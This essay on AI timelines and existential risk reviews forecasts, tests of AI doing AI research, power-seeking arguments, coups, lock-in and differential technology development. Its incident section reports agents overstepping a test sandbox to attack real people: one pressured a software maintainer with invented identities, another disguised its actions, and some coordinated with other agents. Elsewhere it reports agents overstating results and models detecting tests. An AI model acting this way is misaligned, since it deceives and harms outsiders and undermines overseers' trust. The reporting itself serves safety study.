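The AI Futures Project models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025, AI takes over coding and then research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year.

The model's main milestone is the "Automated Coder", which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that, faster coding speeds up the rest of AI research until AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The project expects this stage to take about 1.5 years at full speed, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

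At first, the forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added methods based on company revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He also estimated that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

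The answer depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an informal survey. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts the employees' figure because programmers have greatly overestimated such gains before, and he quotes an estimate of around 1.6 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 to September 2027.

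Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the group's forecasts only slightly. The dates had previously moved later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accuse several news articles of misreporting the changes. Eli Lifland had never expected the dates in *AI 2027* to be typical. When he worked on the scenario, his median for a similar but slightly stronger milestone was already 2030.

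The group estimates that AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. This is a respectable record for such a detailed story, although the forecasters assessed their own accuracy. All their current dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The dates are also uncertain. Brendan Halstead, for example, puts the chance of the Automated Coder arriving at 60 percent by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

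A model with many uncertain inputs can give precise dates without good evidence for them. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. His date differs from Kokotajlo's partly because Kokotajlo's is for the automation of coding, which could happen well before AI automates everything else researchers do.

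### What AI can do in December 2026

AI now solves famous open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The main result behind the disproof also has a Lean proof, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

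These results rule out the idea that AI can only repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of research, because a computer can check a proof with little computation and a model can fail many times before it succeeds. Testing an idea for training a better AI model may take weeks of expensive experiments, and the results can still be ambiguous.

AI can also finish well-specified software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* in May that the vast majority of people he met at those laboratories coded entirely through AI systems (Clark, 2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well informed but not neutral.

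Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. For example, if code has a weight of one third in producing research, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But AI may write longer or less useful code, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him.

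The best evidence about everyday research comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them.

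This is rapid progress, but it also shows how misleading METR's time horizons can be. A model with a 16-hour horizon on tidy software tasks should succeed much more than half the time on a three-hour task, but in OpenAI's own work, agents still failed slightly more often than they succeeded.

### Can AI do AI research?

The forecasts of very fast progress depend on AI that can answer a research question without much help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested this directly by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors then graded the results.

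The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the human authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed direction. When they got negative feedback, they added caveats to their findings instead of looking for better findings. They also ignored explicit rules on time use and paper length.

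Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders may have preferred their own approaches. But the failures were clear, and they were failures of judgment rather than programming.

Epoch AI's test in October measured invention more precisely. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-made method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen this method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, although they ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results.

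Two newer models had already learned about the method in training. They did better but still didn't fully solve the task. We can't tell from their scores whether they could have invented the method, and this problem will recur because each test stops measuring invention once its answer is in new models' training data.

Owen and Bye's comparison is also harsher on the agents than it looks, because it uses a human idea that worked well enough to publish. Many capable researchers given the same problem and budget would not have matched that idea either. The result shows that these agents couldn't reliably replace a successful research team, but not how they compare with an ordinary one.

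AI does much better when a research task has a clear score. Vals AI gave models 24 hours to build a program that compresses a body of text as much as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 needed 1.2505 bits per byte of text, compared with 1.2435 for a leading human-made program, and the attempt cost $443. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the training of a small language model. Prime Intellect warns that methods developed in such contests may not work on large models.

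Judgment may be improving too. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste", roughly the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers. Kirgis and colleagues' test casts doubt on whether that skill carries over to questions without checkable answers.

### Faster research with people still in charge

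AI can speed up research long before it can do a whole project. METR studied this inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks, using internal data and about 15 interviews, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

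This is consistent with the failed research tests. Anthropic told METR that AI had mainly sped up the work of human researchers, who still chose what to try, and that it was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If that were true across the company, progress would have to depend very weakly on productivity, rising with about its fourth root, to be only 1.9 times as fast. Shortages of computing power could explain some of the gap. The 12-fold figure is probably also too high, because it comes from informal polls, and the newest model had been available for only part of the year.

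METR's estimate also has weaknesses. It relies on Anthropic's version of a benchmark index, which mostly covers well-specified tasks, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people, less than a year away. That is possible, but the extrapolation assumes that AI will soon learn to do the parts of research it has so far failed at.

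### Claims of AGI, and the dates people give

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Reuters reported in the Cyprus Mail. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra doesn't clearly meet that standard, since OpenAI wrote two months later that people were still central to its research. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, more modestly called Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space.

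Astra is not yet transformative AI, whatever people call it, because transformative AI is defined by its effects. Forecasts of AGI, automated research and economic transformation are therefore about different events, though news reports often confuse them.

| Forecaster | When made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
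| The same survey | 2023 | Machines can replace people in every occupation | 2116 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99 percent of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| OpenAI | Company goal | An AI researcher | March 2028 |

The two survey answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers evidently hadn't worked out a consistent view, so neither date deserves much weight. The survey also predates most of the progress described above. The company's date is a goal, and its staff have better information than outsiders but also a financial interest in sounding confident.

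The forecasts from 2026 deserve more attention, but they are not independent. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Project's, and both forecasts use METR's data. Their agreement that AI could automate most AI research within about six years is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately. Even if they are right, the wider economy would probably change later, because physical limits and slow adoption hold back growth.

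### What would separate the camps

Few people who have followed the evidence still dispute that AI can do long, well-specified technical tasks, or that it speeds up AI research to some extent. They mainly disagree about whether the same training methods will soon teach AI to do what human researchers still contribute, which is choosing good questions and noticing when an approach has failed. Neither answer is established, because the direct tests cover only three research problems and models improve every few months.

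New versions of those tests would help most. If agents given an unpublished problem in 2027 match the human method's gain instead of reaching 15 percent of it, the case for early automation will be much stronger. If they still finish the engineering but give up on the question, forecasts of around 2028 will look too early. Each round would need enough fresh problems that one lucky or unlucky choice didn't decide the result.

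The pace of progress inside the laboratories is another sign of whether AI is speeding up its own improvement. If it is, Anthropic's rate of progress should keep rising above 1.9 times the old rate even without faster growth in staff or computing power. If the company has mostly had a one-time gain from better tools, the rate should level off.

Better measurements of how much AI raises researchers' productivity would also narrow the range of forecast dates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, and recommends outside interviewers and precise estimates from the company's leaders. An experiment would be more convincing than either. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months.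 A laboratory could randomly assign some teams to make that trade and compare how much research each group finished.

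## How transformative AI could settle humanity's long-term future

People who study existential risk single out AI partly because AI that can do research without people could work on vaccines and weapons as easily as on better AI. Unlike a nuclear weapon, a capable enough AI system could speed up almost every science and help people design pathogens. AI systems can also act, whereas a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Companies already give AI agents a goal and leave them to choose the steps. AI could also make political arrangements permanent, since software doesn't grow old and its owners can copy it exactly.

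Researchers describe four main ways transformative AI could end in existential catastrophe. People could lose control of AI systems that pursue other goals, someone could use AI to kill on a huge scale, a small group could use it to seize power, or people could slowly lose influence because institutions no longer needed them.

### Would AI systems seek power?

Some things are useful for almost any purpose. A machine proving theorems and a machine running a railway would both do better with more money and computers, and both would fail if somebody switched them off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence in 2012, and concluded that many intelligent agents would probably seek resources and try to stay switched on, whatever their final goals.

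The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out this idea as a chain of six claims. It becomes possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and there are strong incentives to do so. Building safe systems is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Some of the unsafe systems seek power over people. Their power grows until humanity has lost all of its own, and that loss is an existential catastrophe.

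Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe goes wrong in inferring that AI systems would pursue power because it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want money want to rule the world. The case for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would pursue so much power that humanity permanently lost its own, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

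One defence of the argument is that training often produces the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one simple agent when few tomatoes looked dry, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but then kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but doubts that they will make AI systems willing to disempower humanity. Language models understand instructions far better than these agents did. He told GPT-4o, an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

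Another defence is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, it is best to keep options open. Suppose a machine can shut down or enter a room with three other states, and can stay forever in whichever state gives it the most reward. If we assign four different rewards to these states at random, shutdown gets the highest only one time in four, so the machine would usually avoid shutdown.

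Thorstad replies that nobody gets their values by shuffling. A person who meets an old woman at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three-quarters of the shuffles rank a crime first, but this doesn't give the person a 75 percent chance of being a criminal. Counting options also gives strange results. Suppose the designers add a sealed region with 96 harmless states, where the machine does things like count sheep. By the same reasoning, 96 percent of the shuffled machines would go there and never come out. Adding harmless states seems like a poor way to make AI safe, so counting options is also a poor way to predict that AI will be dangerous.

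These objections only partly undermine the theorem. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theory predicts little in many situations, because an agent's options can't be ranked by how much power they give. But it finds that the theory is more likely to predict behaviour when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Such situations would be rare, but a mistake would matter most in them. A catastrophe also doesn't require most AI systems to seek power. If companies ran thousands of different systems, a small fraction might be enough.

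Thorstad's experiment with GPT-4o has a different weakness, which is that it assumes a model will act as it says it would. A month after the date of his paper, a British government laboratory found a case in which a model did not act as it had said it would.

### The attack on a software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it gave seven models a challenge on a simulated computer network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed on 28 July that agents in 10 of the runs had gone onto the real internet and taken 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

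In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. One agent also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

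AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with a correct prompt. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this lack of live monitoring was the common failure in several such incidents at different organizations.

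Mythos 5 might be excused if it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They replayed the incident in simulations, adding up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes about its earlier work. Mythos 5 sometimes continued the attack even when the notes explained that the maintainer was real and should be left alone. It also often continued in situations where, if the researchers stopped to ask, it answered that the attack would harm a real person.

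Its reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were very weak. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which many programmers use, a clock that correctly showed 2026, and a message it had posted itself. All these errors favoured continuing the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish their work, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

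They then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios in which a similar attack was possible.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
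| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring, because a more capable model with the same attitude might have got past the obstacles. The low scores of Anthropic's newer models may reflect progress, or the models may have learned to recognize the test, since they were much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs its reasoning correctly described the results it was getting as fabricated.

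The incident supports the early steps of the argument about power much more than the later ones. An agent lied to real people and tried to gain control of their software because this was useful for its task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The incident also weakens the case for trusting what models say about their own values. But the agent was trying to finish the job its operators had given it, and there is no sign that it wanted lasting power. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sealed test environment or attack AISI's own systems. The step from what the agent did to the permanent disempowerment of humanity remains the weakest in the argument, and a safe experiment can't test it directly.

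### Could AI kill everyone?

Even an AI system that wanted to wipe out humanity would need a physical way to do it. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organization, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to refute it by looking at nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate. One of them, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, explains the study to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

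The RAND team couldn't refute the hypothesis, but they couldn't rule out extinction either. People are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. The team thought nuclear war was unlikely to kill everybody, and according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they considered pandemics a bigger threat than either nuclear war or climate change. In every scenario, the AI would have to aim at extinction, control the relevant machinery, hide its plans or persuade people to help, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain the power stations.

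The last requirement is a real obstacle as long as robots can't run an industrial economy. But the study examined extinction, and an existential catastrophe can happen without it. An AI system could take control, leave people alive and keep them working in the power stations. The study also considered each method separately, though an attacker could follow a pandemic with another method. Its findings are a good reason to doubt scenarios in which everyone dies suddenly, but they provide little evidence about whether humanity could lose control of its future.

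### Misuse in biology

AI could also help people who want to cause a catastrophe. Researchers worry most about biology. An attacker would have to get past an AI system's safeguards, obtain a workable design, and make and release the pathogen, which would then have to spread faster than doctors and governments could respond.

A biological attack is probably most likely to fail at the laboratory work. In 1993 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but they had grown a strain that vets use as a vaccine, and nobody fell ill. The cult had money and trained scientists. An expert adviser might have caught the mistake, which is why people worry about AI, but advice alone wouldn't have given the cult practical laboratory skill. Attackers would need less of that skill if automated laboratories took orders from anybody over the internet.

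The safeguards are weaker than they look, since an attacker can choose the least protected model. AISI tested one protection for freely downloadable AI models of proteins, in which developers leave dangerous material out of the training data. It worked, but a user might be able to undo it by training the model further. AISI also found that the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. If the gap in biology is similar, even a company that protects its own model perfectly may delay attackers by less than a year.

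A terrible pandemic might not be an existential catastrophe, because survivors might rebuild. Most attackers would have no use for a weapon that would kill them and everyone they cared about, so the danger comes mainly from what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Every dictator has needed other people to carry out orders. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse orders.

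In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and two colleagues describe how a person or small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state or the head of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside a company could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, and later systems might inherit it if the earlier ones helped train them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan strategy, hack rivals and design weapons.

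Making AI safer doesn't necessarily make a coup less likely. A system that always does what its owner wants would keep people from losing control of AI, but it would also help an owner carry out a coup. To prevent both, AI systems would have to refuse some orders from the people in charge of them, and somebody would have to decide which orders they should refuse.

Exclusive access to the best AI is the weakest part of this scenario. A coup of this kind becomes much harder if rival companies, other branches of government and other countries have AI that is nearly as good. They do at the end of 2026, when several companies' best models are close in capability. Very rapid progress could change that, because a lead of a few months would give a bigger advantage. The plotters would also need machines that can hold buildings and streets, and armies don't yet have nearly enough of them.

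### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose control of their future without a coup, an attack or a power-seeking AI system. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them.

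Suppose AI becomes cheaper than people at one job after another. Several changes follow, each of which makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that keep their human staff lose business to companies that don't, so even reluctant employers switch. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies. A government that gets 5 percent of its revenue from taxes on wages can ignore a general strike that it couldn't have ignored when the share was 60 percent. AI companies then have more influence over laws than voters do, and AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want.

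Some countries already show part of this pattern. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that people should secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

The best objection to the argument is that people can see the danger coming and could use the votes and property they have today to claim a lasting share of what AI produces. Pensioners don't work, yet politicians take great care to avoid upsetting them. Kulveit and his co-authors would answer that countries that protect their people at the expense of growth fall behind their competitors, and that pensioners' rights depend on a state that still needs the rest of the population.

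People who had lost all their influence might still be rich and comfortable. The loss would be existential only if they could never regain that influence.

### How a regime or a set of values could become permanent

A lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to ever change. Past regimes have always changed eventually, as founders died, their heirs disagreed and subjects rebelled. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

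Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. A regime could store a detailed account of its aims, or a whole AI system that understood them, and consult it indefinitely. It could protect this record by keeping several digital copies and using them to correct one another. Suppose it kept eleven copies, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption in a year, and restored them all every year to the majority version. The majority would be corrupted only if at least six copies failed in the same year, which would happen about once in 2 billion years. AI systems could also do the policing, so the regime wouldn't have to rely on people whose loyalty might fade. *AGI and Lock-In* concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution, it could last for millions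 of years.

Perfect copying doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share. If the original instructions were ambiguous, the copies would all interpret them the same way, but might still do something the writers never intended when conditions changed. A rival of similar strength or a large enough natural disaster could also end the regime. For the regime to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the combined yearly risk from all these causes would have to stay below about 1 in 9 million. Nobody has built an institution that reliable, and the claim that AI could do it rests on what seems technically possible.

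The regime might also choose to change. Its founders could include an amendment procedure, or tell the AI systems to follow what later generations decided. Some stability would be welcome, since few people would object to a permanent end to slavery. The danger is that somebody locks in values before people have had time to discover their mistakes. Slavery would be permanent, for example, if the rulers of 1700 had been able to lock in their values.

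### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less, and that many decisions with permanent effects would then arrive close together. If the last century had happened ten times as fast, Hiroshima would have been destroyed 14 months after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but Kennedy and Khrushchev would have thought no faster than they did.

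MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting problems "grand challenges". Besides AI takeover, new weapons and seizures of power, they include how to treat digital minds, if some AI systems turn out to deserve moral consideration, and who owns resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim the Moon or the planets but doesn't clearly settle what a private company may keep.

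MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that many of these questions can sensibly be left to future AI systems, which should be better at solving problems than we are. But some dangers could appear before AI is good enough, or trusted enough, to help with them. Laws and treaties also take years to negotiate, however good the AI's advice is. And some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will lead in AI. Countries might all promise to share power and wealth at that stage, but the eventual leader would have little reason to make that promise later.

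The forecast depends on AI taking over most research, and the time needed for experiments and construction could keep the speedup well below tenfold. Early preparation also has the problem Collingridge described, that people who make rules for a technology before they understand it may make bad ones. That is a reason to prefer preparations that would be useful however fast progress is, such as clear limits on what a government may order its AI systems to do.

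### Protection, existential hope and better futures

The same abilities could make humanity much safer. AI might design vaccines within days of an outbreak, find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them, and help countries check that others are keeping to a treaty. Ord's estimates imply an existential risk of about 7 percent a century from everything except AI. If AI carried a one-time risk of 10 percent and then removed all the others, humanity's cumulative risk would be higher than without AI for about the first 140 years and lower after that. This assumes complete protection, which nobody can guarantee.

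In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define an existential eucatastrophe, the positive counterpart of an existential catastrophe, as an event after which the future has much higher expected value than before. Developing safe AI could be such an event. They call the chance of a eucatastrophe existential hope. The term is useful because someone who thinks only about preventing disaster may overlook ways to make a good future more likely.

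MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. Its main illustration assumes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives will on average be only 10 percent as good as the best it could achieve. The risk of not surviving then reduces expected value by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percent of the best possible value. The shortfall in futures where humanity survives reduces it by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

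A future could fall far short of what was possible without anyone noticing. Many people who owned slaves thought their society was a good one, and later generations may say the same about people who accepted factory farming. A rich civilization that mistreated billions of digital minds, or failed to create good lives when it easily could have, might seem wonderful to its citizens.

The result depends almost entirely on the 10 percent figure. If a free and prosperous civilization would get 90 percent of the way to the best future, the expected loss from not surviving is 18 percent of the best future's value, and the loss from the shortfall is only 8 percent, so survival matters more. Whether 10 or 90 percent is closer to the truth depends on disputed questions about value, including whether a civilization a thousand times larger would be a thousand times better. It is also easier to know that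 extinction is bad than which of two thriving societies is better, and people who set out to perfect the future have often made it worse. Improvements also have to last to matter in the long run. Extinction is permanent, but better values could fade within a few generations unless something preserved them, and the most reliable way to preserve them would be a kind of lock-in.

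## Slowing, speeding up and reordering technological development

Whether humanity can avoid the dangers of new technology depends partly on how much control people have over which technologies arrive, and when. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture is about broad abilities, such as flying across an ocean, not particular machines. It is plausible because several routes usually lead to the same ability and many people have reasons to look for one. If there were even a 5 percent chance per decade that somebody found a route, the chance that nobody had found one after a thousand years would be about 0.6 percent.

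But the conjecture doesn't specify when a technology will be invented. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam-powered device in the first century, and it took about 1,600 years for anyone to build a useful steam engine. The conjecture doesn't specify the order of inventions either, and the order can matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, with a catastrophe hazard rate of 2 percent a year until the defence arrives. The chance of catastrophe in those five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 percent. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years and speeding up the defence by two would remove that risk, even though the world would end up with the same two technologies.

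### Giving up a technology

Giving up technological development altogether looks hopeless, because any country that carried on would gain wealth and military power. People couldn't simply drop the dangerous parts of science either, because the same chemistry makes fertilizer and explosives. *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), by the computer scientist Bill Joy, called for "relinquishment" of the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, but even this narrower proposal covers much of modern research.

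Restraint has worked better when it covered a narrow technology. Scientists have cloned many kinds of mammal since Dolly the sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Few people want one, and dozens of countries forbid it. The ban on biological weapons has been less successful. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty that bans them, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet leaders thought the weapons were worth having. Narrow restraint therefore seems most likely to last when the technology offers little that people can't get in another way, and when others would notice cheating.

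### Changing the order

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Bostrom recommended this in his 2002 paper on existential risks. One of his examples was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many independent groups could build weapons.

Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk. A system that shuts down an overheating reactor makes nuclear power safer, monitoring wastewater for new viruses is a defence, and solar power is a substitute for coal. Governments and charities can support all three kinds by changing what they fund, without banning anything.

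Protective work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It made language models more helpful and less offensive, but it also helped to turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which intensified the race to build stronger ones. Experts still disagree about whether it made the world safer. In biology, an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily might help doctors prepare a vaccine, but it might also help an attacker.

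Some cases are much clearer. Better masks and cleaner indoor air would protect people against almost any airborne disease, and masks can't be used to cause a pandemic. Funders who can't predict the side effects of most research can still start with work like this.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Its molecules would fit together normally, but they would fit badly with those of every other organism.

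Mirror molecules attracted researchers partly because the body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down. Drugs made from them could therefore last longer, and mirror bacteria might produce them cheaply. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was among the scientists working towards a mirror cell. She stopped, and in December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", along with a technical report of about 300 pages.

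They feared that a mirror bacterium could evade most of the defences that limit ordinary bacteria. Immune systems often recognize an invader by cutting up its proteins, and mirror proteins resist cutting, so an infection might grow almost unopposed in people, animals and plants. The viruses that prey on bacteria couldn't reproduce inside it, and other predators might be unable to digest it. It wouldn't necessarily starve, because some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form. A mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could live on light, carbon dioxide and simple minerals.

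Much of this is inference, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. It might grow too slowly outside a laboratory to do much harm. But testing this directly would require making one, and an escape could be irreversible. Adamala and her colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the attempt. They thought making one was at least a decade away. They didn't object to research on individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living cell.

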